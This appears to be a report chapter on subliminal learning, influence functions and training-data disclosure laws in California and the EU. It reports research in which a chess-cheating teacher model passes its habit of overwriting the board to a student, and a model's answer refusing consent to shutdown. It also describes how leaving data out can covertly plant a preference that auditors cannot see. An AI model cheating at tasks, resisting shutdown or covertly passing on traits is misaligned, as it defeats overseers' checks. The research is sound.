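Labelers, filters and auditors all judge a training item by its content, assuming that a careful reader can tell what a model will learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for most text, but it fails in *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model can acquire a preference from data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers.

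### A preference passed on in lists of numbers

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They took two copies of the same chatbot. One copy, the teacher, got a standing instruction to love a particular animal and think about it all the time, and then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list. The other copy, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction. A control student trained on lists from a model with no such instruction.

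Many students picked up the teacher's preference, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. A student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on data from a teacher instructed to love him, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But the Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers *less* often after training on the matching lists, and students built on a European model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

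Filtering for content can't stop this, because the lists contain nothing objectionable. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from control lists. It ranked a biased list above a control list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In some models the preference lies in slightly uneven number frequencies across thousands of lists, so a reviewer could read every list and find nothing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then filled new lists with random numbers drawn at those frequencies, so that neither the order of the numbers nor the prompt mattered. In small Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order matters more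 there.

Tang and colleagues also tried a form of training in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. They screened the text for animal words, but the preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A person reviewing that text would see only the student's writing, not the probabilities the teacher contributed.

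*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher model can pass on abilities and bad habits to a student, as well as harmless preferences such as a liking for pandas. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. Restricting the training to certain layers of the teacher and the student raised the result to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on number lists from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model, though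 this student also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

### Why the starting model matters

Most of these experiments used a teacher and a student that came from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why that helps. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. The vector makes the model favor cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those changes also learns the vector, and so comes to favor cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the preference almost stopped transferring.

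A different model represents cats differently, so the same quirks in the numbers wouldn't give it a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, which is nearly right for number lists. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control student, Tang and colleagues found a median rise of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, the median rise was 0.8 points, which is tiny but real. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of number lists, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage.

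The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce it in a small model by training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. This fragility limits the danger, but a developer who tests a student with the wrong prompt may miss the effect.

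### Learning a fact from text that doesn't state it

Rathi and Radford, whose token filter targeted medical knowledge, acknowledge that some ordinary text also improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on facts that connect two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact the model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find with both names and many with only one, then trained a second model on the remaining text. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the first model got about 660 right. The second model got 261 of these wrong but still got roughly 400 right.

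Some of those 400 may be due to luck, since the test was multiple choice, and the deletions also made some wrong answers less tempting. The search for names must also have missed some sentences. Even so, a reviewer who tried to keep those facts out by deleting what any sensible reviewer would delete would have failed more often than not.

### Estimating what an item does

The alternative is to judge an item by its effect on the model. The exact way to do this is to train the model again without the item and compare, which is hopeless for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training item $z$ and a behavior $z'$, such as a particular answer, the score is

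$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the item's loss. It gives the direction and strength with which training on the item pushes each weight.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse curvature. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss rises when the weights move. Where it rises sharply, the rest of the data hold a weight in place and one item can hardly shift it, so the inverse shrinks that push. Where the loss is nearly flat, the inverse enlarges it.
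- $\nabla L(z')$ is the gradient of the behavior, or how much the model's loss on that answer changes as each weight moves.

A high score means that the answer would become less likely without the item. In a made-up model with two weights, an answer is equally sensitive to both. Item A pushes the first weight with strength 3, and item B pushes the second with strength 1. If we ignore the curvature, A looks three times as important as B. But if the curvature is 6 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing by it gives A a score of 3/6 = 0.5 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2.

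For a model with a billion weights, $H$ is a table with $10^{18}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a chatbot's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks why the crew has to leave. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

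That seems to support the worry that stories about AI shape how models behave. However, Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so deleting the Hal scene would probably have changed very little.

Researchers warn that estimates from influence functions have matched the results of actual retraining poorly. One reason is that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop before that. The formula also considers items one at a time. If a corpus contains two copies of a page, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both copies can look unimportant even if the page matters a great deal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting data in language models.

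Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on data whose effect they had already established by retraining. For example, they removed sentences that illustrate a point of grammar, confirmed that the new model did worse on it, and checked whether influence scores for the original model ranked those sentences highly. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences, up to 86% illustrated the tested point for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the test, since "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

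*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports that reading. For 15 points of grammar, the study retrained without influential sentences that did not directly illustrate the point. Accuracy dropped more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences, so influence scores can find useful data that a search for content would miss. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, compared with 1,730 for Sindlinger and colleagues' entire study.

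### Searching for matching text

A much simpler method is to search the training data for the same words. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, a keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time and did far better than any influence score. It did worse on facts and on two of the other three points of grammar.

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches trillions of tokens and displays the source documents within seconds. A match proves that the model trained on the passage, but the model might have given the same answer without it. The tool would be useless for tracing subliminal learning, because the word "panda" does not appear in the number lists.

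Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B so that its output could be traced. They trained it with the concept labels from Atlas, and it links each group of words it writes to concepts inside the model and to similar training text, though that text didn't necessarily cause the output. The model scores within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the design doesn't seem to reduce performance much.

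### Scoring data before training

Influence functions need a trained model, so they cannot be used to veto data before that model trains on it. In the preliminary research note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) tested whether data can be scored before the final model is trained. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on lists of truly random numbers, without using a teacher model. They then used a simplified influence score, which omits the curvature, to estimate how far each number pushed the model toward naming the elephant as its favorite animal. Finally, they trained a fresh copy that ignored the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from that answer. The share of elephant answers rose from 17% to 80%.

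The same method raised the share only to between 25% and 28% when it used scores from the original model, before any training on the lists. But a reviewer usually wants to prevent a trait, and these early scores worked better for that. Ignoring the 10% of numbers that most favored elephants lowered the share to 12%, and ignoring 27% lowered it to 3%.

The numbers that worked best differed between models, even when only the random starting point or the order of the training data changed. This means nobody could publish a list of harmful numbers for all developers to avoid. The experiment also shows a weakness of vetoes in general. Someone who can leave data out can give a model a preference without adding anything, and an auditor who checked the remaining data would find only random numbers.

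Steering vectors offer another early test. Blank and colleagues added the vector for each of 16 animals to a model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. These frequencies predicted fairly well which preferences a student would later acquire (a rank correlation of 0.75 for Qwen), and the relationship also held in two other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also found that a model usually predicts a biased teacher's lists better with the matching vector added. A developer could perhaps screen a dataset by checking which vectors make it easier to predict, but would have to think of the trait first. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by optimizing a prompt, which might reduce that problem.

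### Trial runs

Before a full training run, a developer can also train a small model without a subset of the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology data. Researchers judge the other methods against this kind of retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers retrain on random subsets of the data and check whether a method's scores predicted the outcome.

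The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, with about 355 million parameters and 5.6 billion training tokens, therefore took about 1/3,500 of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. Leaving out each of the Common Pile's 30 sources in turn would take 31 runs of the smaller size, including one with all the sources, and less than 1% of the full model's compute.

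A small model may not learn the same things as a large one from the same data. Grosse and colleagues found that the texts influencing a small model's answer shared words with it, while those influencing a large model's answer shared its theme. Short runs can also mislead. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, number lists transferred preferences only weakly through much of pretraining, and then the effect rose sharply, so a trial on an early version of the model would have given a developer little reason to worry.

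### A veto or an explanation

| Method | Cost | Largest model | Evidence that it works | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word search | Seconds per answer, once someone has indexed the corpus | 32 billion parameters | Matches are certain, their effect is not | Anyone, if the training data are public |
| Influence functions | A pass over all the data to search | 52 billion | Mixed results against retraining, mostly in small models | Anyone with both the weights and the data |
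| Scores from the starting model | A pass over the candidate data | 8 billion | Mainly animal preferences | Anyone with both the weights and the data |
| Trial runs | One training run per subset | About 7 billion from scratch | Direct, but only for the model in the trial | Developers and well-funded researchers |

Trial runs can already justify excluding a source or a whole category of text. But someone has to suspect the subset beforehand and know which behavior to test, so a trial can't catch a danger nobody has thought of. There are also far too many documents to run a trial on each one.

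Influence functions and text search are mainly tools for explaining a finished model. An explanation can still help with the next model, since developers reuse much of their data, but only if the data have a similar effect there, which Long and Paulo's numbers did not. Such explanations could also be abused if companies or courts come to rely on them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about which data mattered.

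For the small datasets that developers use after pretraining, checking the model after training may be good enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the change in a student model's weights to identify traits it has acquired, without access to the training data. A developer who finds an unwanted trait can discard the student and go back to the starting model, losing only a short training run. Discarding a large model after months of pretraining is far more expensive.

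The most practical defense against subliminal learning is to filter data by the model that generated it, which doesn't require anyone to judge the data itself. Number lists transfer a preference strongly only when teacher and student share a starting model, so a developer could reject such data from any model closely related to the one in training, unless the developer trusts that related model. Reading the lists won't reveal which model wrote them, so this works only if someone recorded the source when the lists were made.

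## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Developers long decided for themselves whether to record where their training data came from and whether to share that record. The European Union and California now require them to publish some facts about the data behind their models, though far fewer than an auditor would want.

### The voluntary model

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which its builders explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. One question on the datasheet is whether any of the content might offend or upset a viewer. Schramowski and colleagues designed their search of ImageNet to help answer that question. Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus years after the dataset was built, without the involvement of its builders.

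Builders can skip any question or the whole document. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The analysis found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that Californians can use, paid or free, with a few exemptions, such as systems built only for federal defense. Under Civil Code section 3111, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data with twelve items. Some items describe the datasets' sources or owners, purpose, approximate size, types of data, and dates of collection and first use. Most of the other items are yes-or-no questions,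 such as whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, cleaned them, or used synthetic data.

A developer would answer yes to the copyright item whether its corpus contained one copyrighted novel or a million. The item on types of data requires the developer to describe the types of labels if a dataset has them, but only the data's "general characteristics" if it doesn't. None of the twelve items requires the developer to disclose whether a person looked at the data.

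Earlier drafts of AB 2013 were stricter. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected, partly over trade secrets. The law also puts no agency in charge of enforcement, so the state will probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, so an author can't sue under AB 2013 merely because a developer trained on her book.

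### The European summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including developers of open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which California does not. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

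The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. BookCorpus, with roughly 1.3 billion tokens, falls in the same range as K2-Horizon's web text, which is about 5,000 times as large.

The form requires more detail about sources. The developer must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images. For pages its own crawler collected, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer if the company is small. But a developer that gets the same pages from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl and describe in general terms how it selected data from it. For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer only has to confirm that it used such data and list the kinds of media.

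The Commission limited the form to protect trade secrets, which in its view include "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". One box is for measures against illegal content, but its instructions exclude "data selection practices". A developer can therefore comply without describing its quality filters.

### A separate duty to examine the data

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring a review. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those for health care or criminal justice. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could harm people, and the data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

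These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed key requirements until December 2027, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners. The new date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is August 2, 2028, according to the accounting firm EY.

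Article 10's duty to examine training data will apply only to systems with particular high-risk uses. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, so the duty won't reach most pretraining. Article 10 also doesn't require a person to look at each item, so a program could do much of the examining. The developer will have to document its methods and give some information to the businesses that use the system, but it won't have to publish the data.

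### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model's European release. The table gives its main answers.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Licenses from rightsholders | Neither yes nor no, but a note about "broad partnerships" |
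| Private datasets from others | Yes, none of them named |
| Most relevant domain names | Kinds of sites, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Data from users | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |

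An outsider can't tell from these answers whether anyone inspected the pretraining data, and the form has no question about it. The only people OpenAI mentions are those who created data, including professionals who produced examples of their work.

OpenAI reveals more about the data it excluded. Its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to skip sites whose owners have opted out, and OpenAI uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites "as a signal" when it decides which websites to exclude. It also filters for quality and safety, but its disclosure, like most technical reports, gives no definitions, thresholds or amounts. OpenAI says only what its measures against illegal content "may include", which doesn't commit it to having used any particular one.

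The summary is a thin record of sources. Reflection discarded about 93% of its English web text before training, so readers can learn little about a model's training data from the name "Common Crawl" unless the developer also explains how it selected the pages. The form requires domain names, but OpenAI described kinds of sites instead, so website owners can't find out whether their sites were among the top 10%.

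The entry on synthetic data may be the most useful. OpenAI names three of the models that wrote the data and states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Someone worried about subliminal learning would want to know both, but the disclosure is incomplete because OpenAI does not name the other models.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even vaguer. It covers all the company's systems in under 300 words and names no dataset or owner. It also dates the start of data collection to about 2018, whereas the European summary dates the earliest crawled data to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Someone else may have captured the oldest pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

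### Who has complied

The European duty had little visible effect on the largest companies until fines were close. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), the advocacy group Open Future criticized the developers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 for failing to publish proper summaries of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. They assessed the five on 242 points, and four passed. The best was for Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

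OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.2 summary July 30, 2026, three days before enforcement began. The summary was due when the model came out in December 2025.

By the start of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Its researchers found some summaries only by accident. The EU keeps no register of them, as the blogger Kieran Maynard found when trying to collect them. The published summaries are also hard to compare because some are incomplete. Google, for example, answered only three of the six questions about sources.

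Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures openness more broadly, scored 13 companies in its December 2025 edition. They tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to last in 2025. The scores can't be used to judge whether the new laws work. All 13 companies' models came out before August 2025, so their European summaries aren't due until August 2027, and AB 2013 was not yet in force.

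Under California's disclosure law, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each posted a document about their training data. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's the most detailed, but found none specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

A developer can also publish a summary that is wrong. Shen and colleagues assess summaries by precision (whether the developer used the data it listed) and recall (whether it listed all the data it used). Recall is again harder to check, and they doubt that regulators will succeed in checking it, given the history of food labeling in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators stopped random testing.

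Honest disclosures may be too broad to be useful. After U.S. law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because an unnecessary warning was less risky than a missing one. OpenAI's statement that its data "may be protected by copyright" similarly limits its risk, since a more specific admission could lead to a copyright suit, which would cost far more than a $2,500 penalty.

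An author can find out whether a developer used her book only if she can search the dataset for it. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no current policy that requires it.

### xAI's challenge

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block it. xAI's first main argument is that its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing their disclosure would amount to taking property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which describes the datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI's second main argument is that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, the test hardest for a government to pass.

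California argues that the training data summaries give consumers facts about a product. That would make them commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports a relaxed test in its brief for *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continued. He found that the training data summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He wrote that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

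xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28. It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, and the constitutional questions will remain open either way. But its reasoning could matter well beyond training data. The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments, if accepted, would call into question other AI transparency laws and disclosure rules in areas such as finance.

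California's lawyers defend the law by stressing how little detail it requires, which makes it harder to argue that the summaries help consumers choose. xAI's position is also awkward, because it has published a European summary for its Grok 4.5 model, and the European form requires more detail about sources. xAI can answer that the European form has clear limits, whereas California's twelve items are only a minimum because the statute introduces them with "including, but not limited to".

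### Contents, reasons and inventories

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even complete and accurate summaries would leave out why the data was included, and people can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to collect. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked institutional sites in English. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into an orderly account, which hides that someone could have decided differently.

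This is close to Hutchinson and colleagues' case for keeping a diary while building a dataset, and it is a fair criticism of a form that leaves out data selection by design. But reasons alone wouldn't be enough either. C4's word list had an obvious purpose, to keep out offensive text, but knowing that purpose would not have revealed what Dodge and colleagues later found, that the list also removed a lot of African American English.

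Others object that disclosure laws already demand too much. The law firm Goodwin (2025) argues that developers who rely on other people's datasets or models may be unable to establish which data is licensed or personal. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects more strongly in Techdirt to AB 412, a separate California bill that lawmakers were considering again in June 2026. The bill would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they trained on. As introduced, *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025) would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if developers did not give them the required information.

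Mullin says developers can't comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and some registered works, such as private software code, aren't public. He expects that large companies would hire lawyers to deal with this and small developers would give up.

He is convincing about ownership, but his argument doesn't extend to a list of contents. A developer may be unable to find out who owns a poem on a web forum, but its crawler needed the page's address to fetch the poem. LAION, a small non-profit, published billions of such addresses. Blankvoort and colleagues also point out that small open-source teams completed the European form properly while the richest companies had not. This suggests that the amount of work had little to do with the largest companies' failure to do so. The form requires far less than AB 412 would, however, so the small teams' success doesn't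 prove that a list of every copyrighted work is feasible.

### Who can keep data out

None of these laws lets an outsider veto an item in a training set. A court enforcing AB 2013 could order a developer to publish a better summary, but the developer could keep every document in its training set. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, and can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, impose fines and require corrective or risk-reducing measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But it will not check whether a developer used a particular work, and its usual remedy for a bad summary would presumably be to require the developer to improve it.

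Authorities can also have AI systems restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as EY notes. Once Article 10 applies, bad training data could be grounds for doing this to a high-risk system. Authorities would be acting against a finished product. The threat may make developers more careful beforehand, but they would still decide which data to drop.

Copyright law comes closer to a check on training data because it lets rightsholders exclude a source before training. A 2019 EU directive lets them reserve their works from text and data mining, and developers must explain in the European disclosure form how they respect these reservations. In practice, a website's owner can put an instruction in a file called robots.txt, and a crawler that honors it will skip the whole site.

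However, whoever runs the website controls this instruction. The novelist whose book ended up in BookCorpus didn't run Smashwords, and people in photographs seldom run the sites that display them. The instruction may also come too late for pages already collected, and it doesn't cover copies on other sites. For sites missing from a developer's published list, the European Commission recommends that the developer tell rightsholders on request whether it used their content from those sites, but the developer is free to refuse.
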